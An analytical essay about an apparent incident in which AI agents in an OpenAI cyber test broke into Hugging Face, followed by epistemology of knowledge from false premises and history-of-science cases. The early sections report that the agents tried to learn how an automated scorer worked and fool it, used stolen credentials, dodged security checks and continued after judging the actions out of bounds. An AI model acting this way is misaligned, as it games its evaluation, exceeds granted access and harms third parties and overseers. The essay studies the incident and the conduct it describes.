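Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were trying to avoid being failed for cheating, whereas early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described an AI looking for the answer key to its test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and by one estimate 30–40% of the programs could not be beaten that way. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and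 fail them for cheating, so they tried to find out how it worked and how to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack at the peak of recruitment. Of these, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for joining, and for about 60 it was the main reason. In addition, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials more broadly, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

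These counts are provisional. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasons and had no time to check its work carefully, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. "Wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote while reasoning through their tasks, and that reasoning may not have caused their actions.

### Instrumental convergence or training?

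One explanation of the break-in is instrumental convergence, meaning that the agents gathered access because access helps with almost any goal. Another is that training had taught them to pursue high scores. Both can be true, because training may explain the agents' goal, while instrumental convergence explains why they used stolen credentials to pursue it.

The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, relayed a more reassuring view, that the agents were "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned". On this view, they took forbidden routes to the goal they had been given and had no other goal. But OpenAI had told them to use one particular flaw, and an agent with only that goal would have reported that the task was impossible. These agents had a different goal, which was to get a passing score. The distinction would not reassure Bostrom either, because his paperclip machine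 also does its damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

ndurner also cited the researcher Herbie Bradley, who pointed out that reward hacking doesn't imply instrumental convergence. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Bradley is right, because an AI can exploit a badly designed score without acquiring anything it could use elsewhere. So we have to look at what else these agents did.

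The agents gathered resources. They got onto the internet, collected credentials and built tools that any of them could use, and some wrote about increasing the abilities of the whole group. They showed much less sign of self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One that still had a very large budget for further work agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cares only about its own score loses little by doing this if it thinks the score is already lost, but it gains nothing either. Some agents apparently had a further motive to help their peers. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this motive.

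The agents did little to resist human control. They often dodged automated security checks that blocked their next step, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. When Hugging Face cancelled their stolen credentials, one agent told the others that its credential no longer worked, and another decided to wait.

Training might explain even the gathering of resources. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using a credential exposed online. The model that later did most of the hacking was trained during this period, when agents had a message board and internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. It may have learned that using other people's credentials and asking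 other agents for help led to higher scores. If so, it could have been repeating a habit in July rather than working out again that access is useful.

The evidence so far doesn't separate these possibilities. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour. Testing similar agents on tasks quite unlike their training would also help. If they still gathered access wherever it was useful, that would favour instrumental convergence, because a habit should be strongest in familiar settings.

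For now, the most plausible answer is both. Training probably produced the pursuit of scores, and many of the agents treated access as a means to higher scores in their written reasoning. This is a limited kind of instrumental convergence, far short of what Thorstad called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### Which premises gain support?

The break-in supports the premise that capable AI systems will pursue goals persistently. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. The finding fits the lesson Yudkowsky drew from the o1 exercise, but it does not support Omohundro's older argument that systems would make themselves consistent.

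The agents weren't consistent in any case. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something interesting. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. An agent that judged every action by its effect on the score would not have had these scruples.

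The break-in also supports the premise of misalignment, since the agents knowingly did things their developer didn't want. Carlsmith and Amodei use versions of this premise, as the early authors did, so the break-in makes both the original argument and the repairs more probable.

The break-in does not support the discontinuity premise, because OpenAI's account describes two months of warnings before it. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and in late June they took control of an internal system that supplied their software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the break-in followed within days. The warnings came well before any AI could take over the world, as critics who doubt a sudden jump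 would expect. But OpenAI did not act on them in time, which supports the reply that seeing a fault is easier than fixing it.

No single system dominated either. The agents relied on each other's discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This resembles Carlsmith's picture of many systems that are dangerous together more than Yudkowsky's of one AI that outwits everybody. The attack faded when most of the agents stopped running, apparently because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

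### Muehlhauser's experiment with an AI grader

The break-in prompted Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, to ask how prescient early writers on AI safety had been. He gave several texts from before 2015 to versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked how accurate each text seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false. In his summary of the answers, Yudkowsky's 2006 draft and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. For Omohundro's 2008 paper, his summary was that some of the drives had now been observed, although AI systems had not taken the form Omohundro expected.

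Muehlhauser also included the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, in which he, Yudkowsky and Amodei took part. Muehlhauser reported with amusement Claude's main conclusion, that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room.

Claude's verdict on Yudkowsky and Bostrom resembles the more flattering story about the bridge inspector, who noticed a real sag and blamed the wrong part, but it is weak evidence. Muehlhauser said he had not vetted the assessments. He asked Claude to criticise and correct its own findings, which may not remove a bias that was there from the start. Claude also had information about how AI had turned out, so it could easily read a vague early remark as a prediction. Muehlhauser reported no comparison with sceptics. If Claude also found that sceptical texts from the same years had the problem mostly right, its verdict on Yudkowsky would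 mean little.

"The shape of the problem" is also an easy standard to meet if it means only that capable AI would be hard to control. It would be more useful to ask which specific claims the early authors made and their rivals rejected.

Reward hacking is weak evidence for the original argument. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that AI researchers had seen it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight section. Anyone who knew this literature could have predicted that later systems would also exploit badly designed rewards.

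The early authors went further than this. Omohundro claimed that advanced systems with many different goals would try to acquire resources, and Yudkowsky warned that behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to what a more powerful system would do. The cyclist did not look for credentials or try to fool the researchers. If the Hugging Face agents gathered access because they had worked out that it was useful, Omohundro deserves some credit for a prediction that the older experiments didn't already imply. He deserves less if they merely learned the habit in training.

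### Can any evidence count against the argument?

Eight months before the break-in, Barnett and colleagues complained that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new fact after it appears and never make clear predictions in advance. They argued that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence, not earlier systems, is in practice unfalsifiable. They compared Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Many motives are consistent with bringing cookies, but without specific evidence of a plot, we should assume he is being generous.

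In material that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares listed failures that they took as evidence of "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed people in a test, chatbots that flattered users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that all of these faults are rare and distinctly human, and noted that Hitler was a real person.

The Hugging Face agents often seemed human in this sense. One pressed another to keep its promise to sacrifice its run, and the reluctant agent decided that fairness required it. This counts somewhat against the idea of an alien mind and fits better with the humanlike characters in Amodei's repair.

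But a human-like AI could still be dangerous. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that a human who became superintelligent would also be likely to cause a disaster, because their preferences would differ from other people's. Another answered that he would worry only if one agent had more power than all other agents and humans combined, and he put the chance of that within ten years below 0.001%. So the danger from a human-like AI may depend on one system becoming dominant, though Carlsmith argued that many systems could do the same harm together. A third reader objected that an argument without alien preferences would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

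Other readers defended arguments that rest on logic more than on experiments. They reasonably argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today doesn't show that we are safe. But if good behaviour by current AI isn't evidence about superintelligence, defenders need to explain why bad behaviour is.

The pessimists can explain why AI is friendly in conversation. Developers train it to seem friendly, so we should expect this whether its underlying goals are good or bad. Nobody deliberately trains an AI to break into another company's servers, so a break-in is more informative. However, it supports the pessimists over the sceptics only if the sceptics thought it less likely than the pessimists did, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks.

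The scale of the attack is harder for them to explain, because they expected failures to be rare and developers to patch them over successive versions. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. They could answer that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, and that the main model was an unreleased prototype running without some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. How OpenAI's next models behave when given impossible tasks will be a better test of the claim about patching.

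The same test could count against the repaired argument. Suppose developers fix the faults behind the break-in and then build three more generations of increasingly capable agents, which stop and say so when a task is impossible, even in unfamiliar settings and with no sign that anyone is watching. Suppose also that this result has a 90% chance if safe systems are fairly easy to build, and a 30% chance if they are as hard to build as Carlsmith's third step claims. His 40% probability for that step would then fall to about 18%. If his other figures stayed the same, his overall estimate would fall from about 5% to 2.3%.

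The 30% allows for agents that behave well only because they are hiding other goals. Someone who thinks a clever enough AI would always hide such goals might raise that figure to 90%, and then the same observations wouldn't change the estimate at all. The charge of unfalsifiability would then apply to the repair as much as to the original. To avoid that charge, defenders would have to name evidence that a deceptive AI could not fake, perhaps from methods that read a model's goals from its internal workings, and say beforehand which findings would change their minds.

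## Can a belief be well founded if its stated premise was false?

New evidence about AI changes what people should believe now, but it can't change the evidence Yudkowsky had in 2006. If he turns out to be right about the danger but wrong about one of his premises, was he right by luck? Philosophers have argued for decades about people who reach true conclusions from false premises, using examples that are much simpler than AI and whose facts everyone can agree on.

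### True by luck

Many philosophers once thought that knowing something means believing it, having good reasons for believing it, and being right. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who meet all three conditions and still don't seem to know. *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness* (Bernecker 2022) retells a later case of the same kind. Smith has good evidence that Nogot, who works in his office, owns a Ford, so he concludes that someone in his office owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one but, unknown to Smith, another colleague, Havit, does. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, yet almost everyone agrees that he doesn't know it. He was right through epistemic luck, which means that the way he reached his true belief could easily have led to a false one.

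An old remedy was to add a fourth condition for knowledge, that the reasoning must not depend on a falsehood. Smith fails this condition because he relied on the false premise that Nogot owns a Ford. The condition doesn't rule out every kind of luck. Someone driving past the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts may be right that it is a barn only by luck, though he hasn't reasoned from a false premise. Still, the condition looks like a sensible rule for people who reason from premises. By this rule, someone whose forecast about AI depended on a false premise didn't know it would come true, even if it does.

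The rule applies only if the reasoning depended on the falsehood. Suppose Smith also has equally good evidence that Havit owns a Ford. He is still wrong about Nogot, but he now knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, because he could forget about Nogot and still have good reason to believe it. Philosophers on all sides accept that people can have knowledge despite a falsehood in this way.

### The miscounted audience

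In 2005 Ted Warfield proposed a harder case. A speaker has brought 100 copies of a handout to his talk. He counts 53 people in the room and concludes that he has enough. But he counted one person twice, because that person changed seats during the count, so there are only 52. Warfield thought the speaker plainly knows that he has enough handouts, even though he inferred it from a false premise.

If Warfield is right, his example refutes a principle that Federico Luzzi named in *Counter-Closure* (2010). Counter-closure is the principle that if you know a conclusion, and believe it solely because you competently deduced it from certain premises, then you know those premises. It reverses closure, the principle that if you know a premise and competently deduce a conclusion from it, you know the conclusion. Nobody can know that a room holds 53 people when it holds 52. So if the speaker knows that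 he has enough copies, and believes it only because he deduced it from the figure 53, counter-closure is false.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend the principle in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*. They hold that only things we know can justify our other beliefs. If the speaker knows his conclusion, he must be justified in believing it. If he believes it solely because of one premise, that premise must provide the justification, so he must know the premise too. They think the speaker does know that he has enough copies, but doesn't believe it solely because of the figure 53.

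### Does the knowledge come from the falsehood?

Warfield held that a belief inferred from a false premise can be knowledge. So does Peter Klein, whom de Almeida and Fett (2019), in *Knowledge from Non-Knowledge*, credit with starting the debate. In one of Klein's examples, Virginia's parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve. She concludes that there will be presents in the morning, and Klein thinks she knows this. He calls her belief about Santa a useful falsehood. She has good reason to hold it, because she trusts her parents, and it entails the truth that someone will put presents under the tree, which supports the same conclusion. Klein thinks the availability of this better inference is enough to give Virginia knowledge, even though she reasoned from the belief about Santa.

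Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, argues that people in such cases have knowledge only if they also believe the nearby truth and have good reason to. In his version of another of Warfield's examples, Ted wakes indoors from a nap with no idea how long he has slept. A reliable source has told him that his expensive watch sets itself by radio from an atomic clock. The watch reads 2:58, though the time is actually 2:56, and Ted concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven.

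Suppose Ted also has good reason to think that when his watch is wrong, it is only slightly wrong. If he learned that the time wasn't exactly 2:58, he would still be justified in thinking it was about three. Montminy says Ted knows he isn't late, and his false belief is harmless. Now suppose instead that Ted has no idea what the watch does when the radio signal fails. If he learned that the time wasn't exactly 2:58, he would have no good reason to think it was close to three. Montminy says that in this case Ted doesn't know he is on time, even though he is.

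Ball and Blome-Tillmann treat the handout case similarly. On their view, the speaker consciously thinks "53", but he also believes, without putting it into words, that there are about 53 people in the room, and he relies on that belief. In support, they argue that he wouldn't start worrying about his handouts if someone who had counted the room fifteen times told him that the number was certainly not 53.

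Luzzi (2019) defends Warfield in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*. He objects that the speaker believes there are about 53 people only because he believes there are exactly 53. If so, the knowledge still comes from the falsehood, with one extra step in between. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply in a later paper, *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, that the speaker gets both beliefs from the truth that his count came to 53.

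Luzzi also gives an example of a person who doesn't use everything she knows. Suppose it takes 20 red draws in a row from a bag, with each ball put back, to know that the next ball will be red. Sam draws 19 and concludes that the next ball will be red. She knew that a colleague had drawn a red ball from the same bag that morning, but it has slipped her mind. Luzzi says that Sam doesn't know her conclusion is true, because she is one draw short, though she would have 20 if someone reminded her of the colleague's draw. He thinks this is a problem for anyone who says that a truth can give us knowledge merely because we are disposed to believe it. Ball and Blome-Tillmann agree that Sam doesn't know, but they reply that their speaker, unlike Sam, is using the truth that gives him knowledge.

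In *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, Hofmann and Kohl (2025) also deny that the speaker's knowledge comes from the false count, but they don't rely on the belief that there are about 53 people. On their account, the speaker knows that his counting gave the answer 53 and that in a room like this it is off by about five at most. From this he can infer that there are fewer than 100 people. If he doesn't know how far off his counting might be, they say, he doesn't know that he has enough handouts either.

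Philosophers haven't settled this question. Lee, in *Reconsidering the Alleged Cases of Knowledge from Falsehood*, argues that an inference with a false crucial premise doesn't by itself support its conclusion. His example involves phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Someone reasons that phlogiston exists, that if it does then modern chemistry contains some falsehoods, and that modern chemistry therefore contains some falsehoods. The conclusion may well be true, but nobody could come to know it this way. On the other side, Leonard (2024), in *Knowledge, false belief, and reductio*, offers a new kind of case in which someone seems to gain knowledge from an essential false belief, with no nearby truth to take its place.

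For judging a forecaster, Warfield's side and Montminy's differ less than they seem to. Klein accepts a false premise only if there is a nearby truth that the person's evidence supports. Bernecker points out that anyone who accepts knowledge from falsehood also has to explain why the speaker knows and Smith doesn't. He lists Warfield and Luzzi among those who have suggested that the speaker knows because his reasoning could not easily have led him to a false conclusion.

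Others have suggested that a false premise can give knowledge if it is close to the truth. Ball and Blome-Tillmann describe a case that suggests closeness isn't enough. Bill, a traveller, wants to know whether he will need a winter coat in Toronto in March, and finds that the average low is −5°C. He misremembers the formula for converting this to Fahrenheit, then mistypes the numbers, and gets 18°F. The right answer is 23°F, so he isn't far off, and he is right to pack the coat. But he is right by luck, because if he had typed the numbers correctly into his faulty formula, he would have got 49°F and left the coat at home.

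### Reasons a person has and reasons a person uses

Sam had enough evidence in her memory to know that the next ball would be red, but she wasn't using all of it. Philosophers say a person has propositional justification for a claim if her evidence supports it, whether or not she has noticed. She has doxastic justification if she also believes the claim because of that support.

Both kinds of justification come in degrees. Ball and Blome-Tillmann say that if a claim is 30% probable given certain facts, those facts justify 30% confidence in it. A person's confidence is doxastically justified only if she is justified in believing those facts, they support her level of confidence, and she has that level of confidence because they support it. If a forecaster's evidence supports 30% and he is 95% sure, his confidence isn't justified, even if the event happens.

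Suppose the inspector who condemns every bridge had photographed the sagging deck but never looked at the photograph. The photograph in her file supported closing the bridge, so she had propositional justification. But she closed the bridge out of habit, so she had no doxastic justification.

A later repair can show that an author had good reasons available without showing that he used them. If someone in 2021 built a sound argument entirely from facts that an author knew in 2008, it would show that the author's evidence supported the conclusion, but not that he believed the conclusion because of that evidence. If the repair also relied on facts from after 2008, it wouldn't even show that his evidence supported the conclusion.

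So we need to ask three questions about an author whose argument someone has repaired:

1. Did the author's evidence at the time support the corrected premise?
2. Did the author believe that premise, or something close to it?
3. Would the author's belief in the conclusion have survived losing the false premise?

The third question goes further than the removal test because it concerns what the person would have gone on believing, and why. The belief has to survive because the author's remaining evidence supports it, so stubbornness shouldn't count in the author's favour. The inspector who condemns every bridge would have kept this one closed after learning that the cables were sound, but only because she closes them all.

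The inspector who saw the sag does well on all three questions. Her evidence supported the claim that the deck had lost its support, she believed that claim, and if engineers had told her the cables were sound, she would have kept the bridge closed and looked for another cause. Her mistake about the cables was as harmless as the speaker's mistake about the 53rd person.

### Applying the questions to the sudden jump

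The discontinuity premise, that one AI system will suddenly leap far ahead of all others, was unsupported, though nobody has shown it to be false. Under counter-closure, the lack of support is still a problem, because a person has to know his premises to know what he infers from them, and he doesn't know a premise he holds on weak evidence, even if it is true. If an AI system did leap ahead next year, his premise would turn out to be true, but that wouldn't show that he knew it in 2008.

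To apply the questions, we need an equivalent of "about 53". The best candidate is the weaker premise that AI will become able to overpower people, whether quickly or slowly, before they have learned to make it safe. Yudkowsky was committed to this if he thought a jump would leave people no time to learn. Carlsmith's argument also depends on something like it, since he expects catastrophe only if people fail to correct misaligned systems in time.

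Yudkowsky's evidence gave the weaker premise some support. His point that a mind could physically run far faster than a human brain was a reason to think that AI could eventually overpower people, whether suddenly or gradually. The story of the tanks was a reason to doubt that developers would notice a bad goal in testing. Climate change, Garfinkel's example of an unheeded warning, was also known in 2008. However, none of this shows how likely people are to fail when they have decades of warnings. We can't count the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on in 2026, because nobody had them in 2008. So the evidence available in 2008 made the weaker premise a serious possibility, but didn't show that it was likely to be true.

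If Yudkowsky believed in the jump and saw what followed from it, then he believed the weaker premise in the same sense that the speaker believed there were about 53 people. The relevant question is whether he also expected people to fail if AI improved gradually. His 2006 draft included a fallback strategy in case no jump came, so he had thought about gradual progress and believed that people would still have to make AI safe. But he also seems to have thought that they would have more options, and he didn't say how likely they would be to fail.

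We have the least evidence about whether Yudkowsky would have kept his belief if he had given up the premise. His long debate with Hanson doesn't settle this, because Hanson didn't persuade him. By 2013 he was treating the returns on self-improvement as an open question, yet by 2022, according to Garfinkel, he was almost certain of doom. This doesn't show that his belief never depended on the jump, because he may still have expected one, and by then he had many more years of AI research to go on. Some of his confidence may also have come from an intuition that he never turned into premises.

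If he said before 2010 how likely he thought catastrophe was under gradual progress, that would be much stronger evidence than his word today, especially if he gave his reasons.

In his favour, Yudkowsky could have given up the jump and still had a second line of argument, the tanks and the smiley faces. Smith, with good evidence about Havit, could likewise lose one line of reasoning and still have another. But Smith's evidence about Havit was enough to support his whole conclusion. The tank story supports the conclusion that a powerful AI might have a dangerous goal that nobody had noticed, but not that catastrophe is the default outcome.

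The answers differ for the other two authors. On Adamczewski's reading, so much of *Superintelligence* depended on the jump that, without it, Bostrom would have needed new support for several other steps. Omohundro's argument about drives doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so he could have given up the jump without weakening that argument. But his conclusion was also weaker than the claim that catastrophe is the default.

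### How much room for error?

The comparison with the handouts is too favorable to a confident forecaster, because the speaker's conclusion has a very wide margin for error. If his count of 53 is off by at most five, there are between 48 and 58 people in the room, and he has 100 copies. Suppose he had brought 55. His conclusion that he had enough would still be true, since 52 people are present, but he wouldn't know it, because there could have been 58. His evidence, his mistake and the number of people are the same in both cases.

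Conclusions about AI risk differ in the same way. With Carlsmith's figures, the chance of catastrophe came to about 5%, or about 20% if a jump left people helpless. If we take these numbers as a rough guide, the conclusion that the risk was above 1% holds with or without the jump, but the conclusion that it was above 10% depends on the jump. Neither 5% nor 20% comes close to justifying virtual certainty, and a forecaster's virtual certainty is unjustified if any important premise is wrong.

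The size of the mistake matters too. The speaker was off by about 2%. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that develops nanotechnology in about a week. If AI took ten years to gain a similar amount of power, he would be off by a factor of about 500, and people would have ten years to notice and respond.

A forecaster of catastrophe also has little way of knowing how wrong he might be. People have counted the people in a room before, so they have a fair idea of how inaccurate their counts are, and Hofmann and Kohl think the speaker needs this knowledge. Nobody has observed intelligence explosions to compare with the predictions. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't calculate the likelihood of a jump from any confirmed theory, so he is more like Ted when Ted doesn't know what his watch does without a radio signal. Even Virginia has more evidence than he does. Hofmann and Kohl suggest that she knows there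 will be presents because there were presents in earlier years, and that she would know this without believing in Santa Claus.

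## How have science and mathematics credited people whose first argument failed?

In the handouts example, everyone can agree that 52 people were in the room. But scientists and mathematicians may have to wait decades to learn whether a conclusion is true and which premise failed. They can't decide how much credit the person who first argued for the conclusion deserves until they know both.

Four cases are old enough to compare. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Prout, an English physician, claimed that all atoms are built from hydrogen. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued that continents move. Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist, forecast mass famine.

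| | Original argument | Flaw | Repair | What carried over | Credit today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe (1879) | Swapping colours along chains of countries always frees a colour | Two swaps can clash | A computer-assisted proof in 1976 | The chains and the overall strategy | For the method, not the theorem |
| Prout (1815) | Atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's | Chlorine's is about 35.5 | Isotopes | The pattern of near-whole numbers | For an early and partly correct guess |
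| Wegener (1912) | Rocks, fossils and ancient climates match across oceans, so continents have moved | The forces he proposed are far too weak | Plate tectonics | The movement and much of the evidence for it | For the discovery, not the mechanism |
| Ehrlich (1968) | Population will outrun food, so hundreds of millions will soon starve | Harvests rose and birth rates fell | Slower environmental damage in place of imminent famine | Concern about the number of people | Disputed |

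### Kempe's fifth neighbour

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of them. Every flat map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. If he left that country blank, he could colour the rest with four colours, because it was smaller than the smallest map that needs five. If Kempe could always find one of those four colours for the blank country too, the map wouldn't need five, contradicting his assumption.

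The blank country has no colour left only if its neighbours use all four. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Starting at the red neighbour, you trace every country you can reach through red and green countries alone. If you don't reach the green neighbour, you can swap red and green in all the countries you traced. The red neighbour turns green, and the blank country can be red. If you do reach the green neighbour, the chain and the blank country form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. You can then swap blue and yellow in the same way, starting from the blue neighbour, and paint the blank country blue.

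This part of the proof is correct. If the country has five neighbours, however, two of them may share a colour, and Kempe made two swaps to free that colour. Either swap works alone, but making both can give two touching countries the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map in 1890 on which this happens.

Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves five colours are always enough, because with five colours available, a country with five neighbours needs only one swap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Like Kempe, they listed arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in any map, and showed that none of them can appear in a smallest map needing five colours. Kempe's list was very short, but theirs had well over a thousand entries, and they needed a computer to check them.

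Mathematicians credit Appel and Haken with the four-colour theorem, but they still name Kempe chains after Kempe. He would deserve that credit even if his conclusion had been false, because Heawood used the chains to prove the five-colour theorem. The 1976 proof did not repair Kempe's own, since nobody, including Kempe, knew between 1890 and 1976 whether four colours were enough.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

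Prout noticed in 1815 that the known atomic weights were close to whole multiples of hydrogen's. A year later he suggested that atoms of the other elements are clusters of hydrogen atoms. Chlorine did not fit the pattern, because chemists carefully measured its weight at about 35.5.

Some chemists tried to save the idea by making the basic unit half a hydrogen atom, and later a quarter. A rule based on quarters can hardly fail, because no number is more than an eighth away from a multiple of a quarter.

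The better explanation came from twentieth-century physics. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in mass. About 75.8% of its atoms have a mass close to 35 and 24.2% a mass close to 37, so the average is roughly 0.758 × 35 + 0.242 × 37 = 35.5. Francis Aston measured the masses of individual isotopes, found nearly all of them close to whole numbers, and won a Nobel Prize in 1922.

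Prout had noticed a real pattern. In 1901, before anyone knew about isotopes, the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that chance would put so many atomic weights this close to whole numbers at most once in a thousand times. But Prout's explanation was only partly right, because most nuclei also contain neutrons, which physicists discovered in 1932. His claim about the weights of the natural elements was false, and a chemist who rejected it in 1850 because of chlorine was reasoning well.

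### Wegener's evidence and Wegener's forces

Wegener presented his theory to German geologists in January 1912, when he was 31 and had been reading seriously about geology for only about four months. Others had already noticed that the coasts of the Atlantic seem to fit together. The Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism* lists Francis Bacon and Alexander von Humboldt among them, but notes that none had thought of continental drift in quite Wegener's way.

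Geologists knew that continents now far apart had similar fossils. Many supposed that animals and plants had crossed between them on land bridges that later sank. Wegener objected that continents float on denser material, so a bridge made of continental rock could not sink to the ocean floor. His theory that the continents had once formed a single landmass explained the fossils without bridges. It also explained traces of an ancient ice age in Australia, India, South Africa and South America. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, these traces are scattered over almost half the modern globe but clustered around the South Pole on his map, and his explanation impressed even his critics.

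Wegener's account of what moved the continents was much worse. He proposed tidal forces and forces from the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys needed only a few calculations to show that these were far too weak, as Fano and Macchia recount in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*. Wegener also thought Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the gap must be widening by about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast. In 1912 he relied on a false claim that continental rock melts at a higher temperature than the material beneath it, which made it easier to imagine solid continents moving through something fluid.

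Between 1954 and 1960, geophysicists tested continental drift by measuring the magnetism of old rocks, which preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the rocks formed. The results showed that continents had moved relative to one another. Geologists then found that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. They now accept plate tectonics, the theory that large plates of the Earth's outer shell move and carry the continents with them. Wegener was right that the continents move, but he wrongly thought they pushed through the ocean floor.

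The fossils, rocks and glacial traces Wegener cited still support the claim that continents have moved if we remove the tides and the Earth's rotation from his argument, so those forces were not an essential premise. Wegener seems to have understood this. In 1912 he wrote that scientists would have to establish the movements before they could hope to find the causes. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes the chapter on causes in the third edition of his book as decidedly more tentative than the rest. In the 1929 edition, as quoted in Today in Science History, he wrote that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared".

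### Credit for the parts that worked

A general account that philosophers developed for theories also fits these verdicts. Scientific realists argue that a very successful theory must be at least roughly true, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents point to the many successful theories that scientists later rejected. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply that only the parts of a theory that produced its success deserve credit, and that those parts have generally survived.

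Augustin Fresnel's theory of light is a standard example. It led to the surprising and correct prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, yet Fresnel thought light waves were vibrations in the ether, a material that does not exist. Kitcher can say that the ether contributed nothing to this success, which came from the rest of the theory. Psillos thinks the ether did contribute, but only as the carrier of light waves, a role he assigns to the electromagnetic field.

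Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that the scientists who held these theories could not tell which parts were responsible for the theories' success. Three of them considered ideas indispensable that later scientists discarded. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe electromagnetism, insisted that energy could travel between bodies only through a material substance. The biologist August Weismann argued that cells could come to differ only if each received a different share of the hereditary material, but we now know that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes. Antoine Lavoisier, one of the founders of modern chemistry, found it hard to conceive of heat without a fluid that flows between particles.

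If Stanford is right, a philosopher who now calls the ether idle is relying on knowledge that Maxwell lacked. Realists would then need a way to identify which parts of a theory account for its success before later science shows which parts survive. Some philosophers reply that Psillos's test doesn't depend on hindsight, though they may still doubt that he has applied it successfully.

Stanford also warns against giving credit too easily. He points out that creationist biology divides organisms into species nearly as modern biology does. Almost every failed theory gets something right, so it means little to call its author "partly right" without saying which part was right and what it contributed. Kitcher compares realists to an author who is confident of each main claim in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Stanford answers that the scientists behind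 the great rejected theories were more often wrong about their main thesis.

His objection concerns how far we can trust today's theories, but it also affects how we judge people. Maxwell deserves enormous credit for his equations, but he misjudged what they required. This is a reason to be careful with even a great scientist's opinion about which of his assumptions are indispensable. Wegener showed better judgement than Maxwell here. He separated his evidence from the forces he proposed before Jeffreys attacked those forces, so we don't need hindsight to separate them. Kempe gave no such warning about the case of five neighbours.

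### Ehrlich and the test of a revision

People who defend a failed argument usually keep the conclusion and change something else. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this was a normal part of science, since researchers rarely abandon a promising theory at the first bad result. He proposed judging a series of revisions by what they predict, calling them progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only protect the theory from known results.

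Lakatos himself used Prout's hypothesis as an example. The half-size and quarter-size units only reconciled the hypothesis with chlorine's atomic weight, but the idea of isotopes led physicists to expect whole-number masses that nobody had yet measured. Wegener's opponents also made revisions. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had risen across the oceans and later sunk. Fano and Macchia object that the only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. By contrast, the theory of sea-floor spreading implied that the sea floor should be older further from the ridges, and drilling confirmed this.

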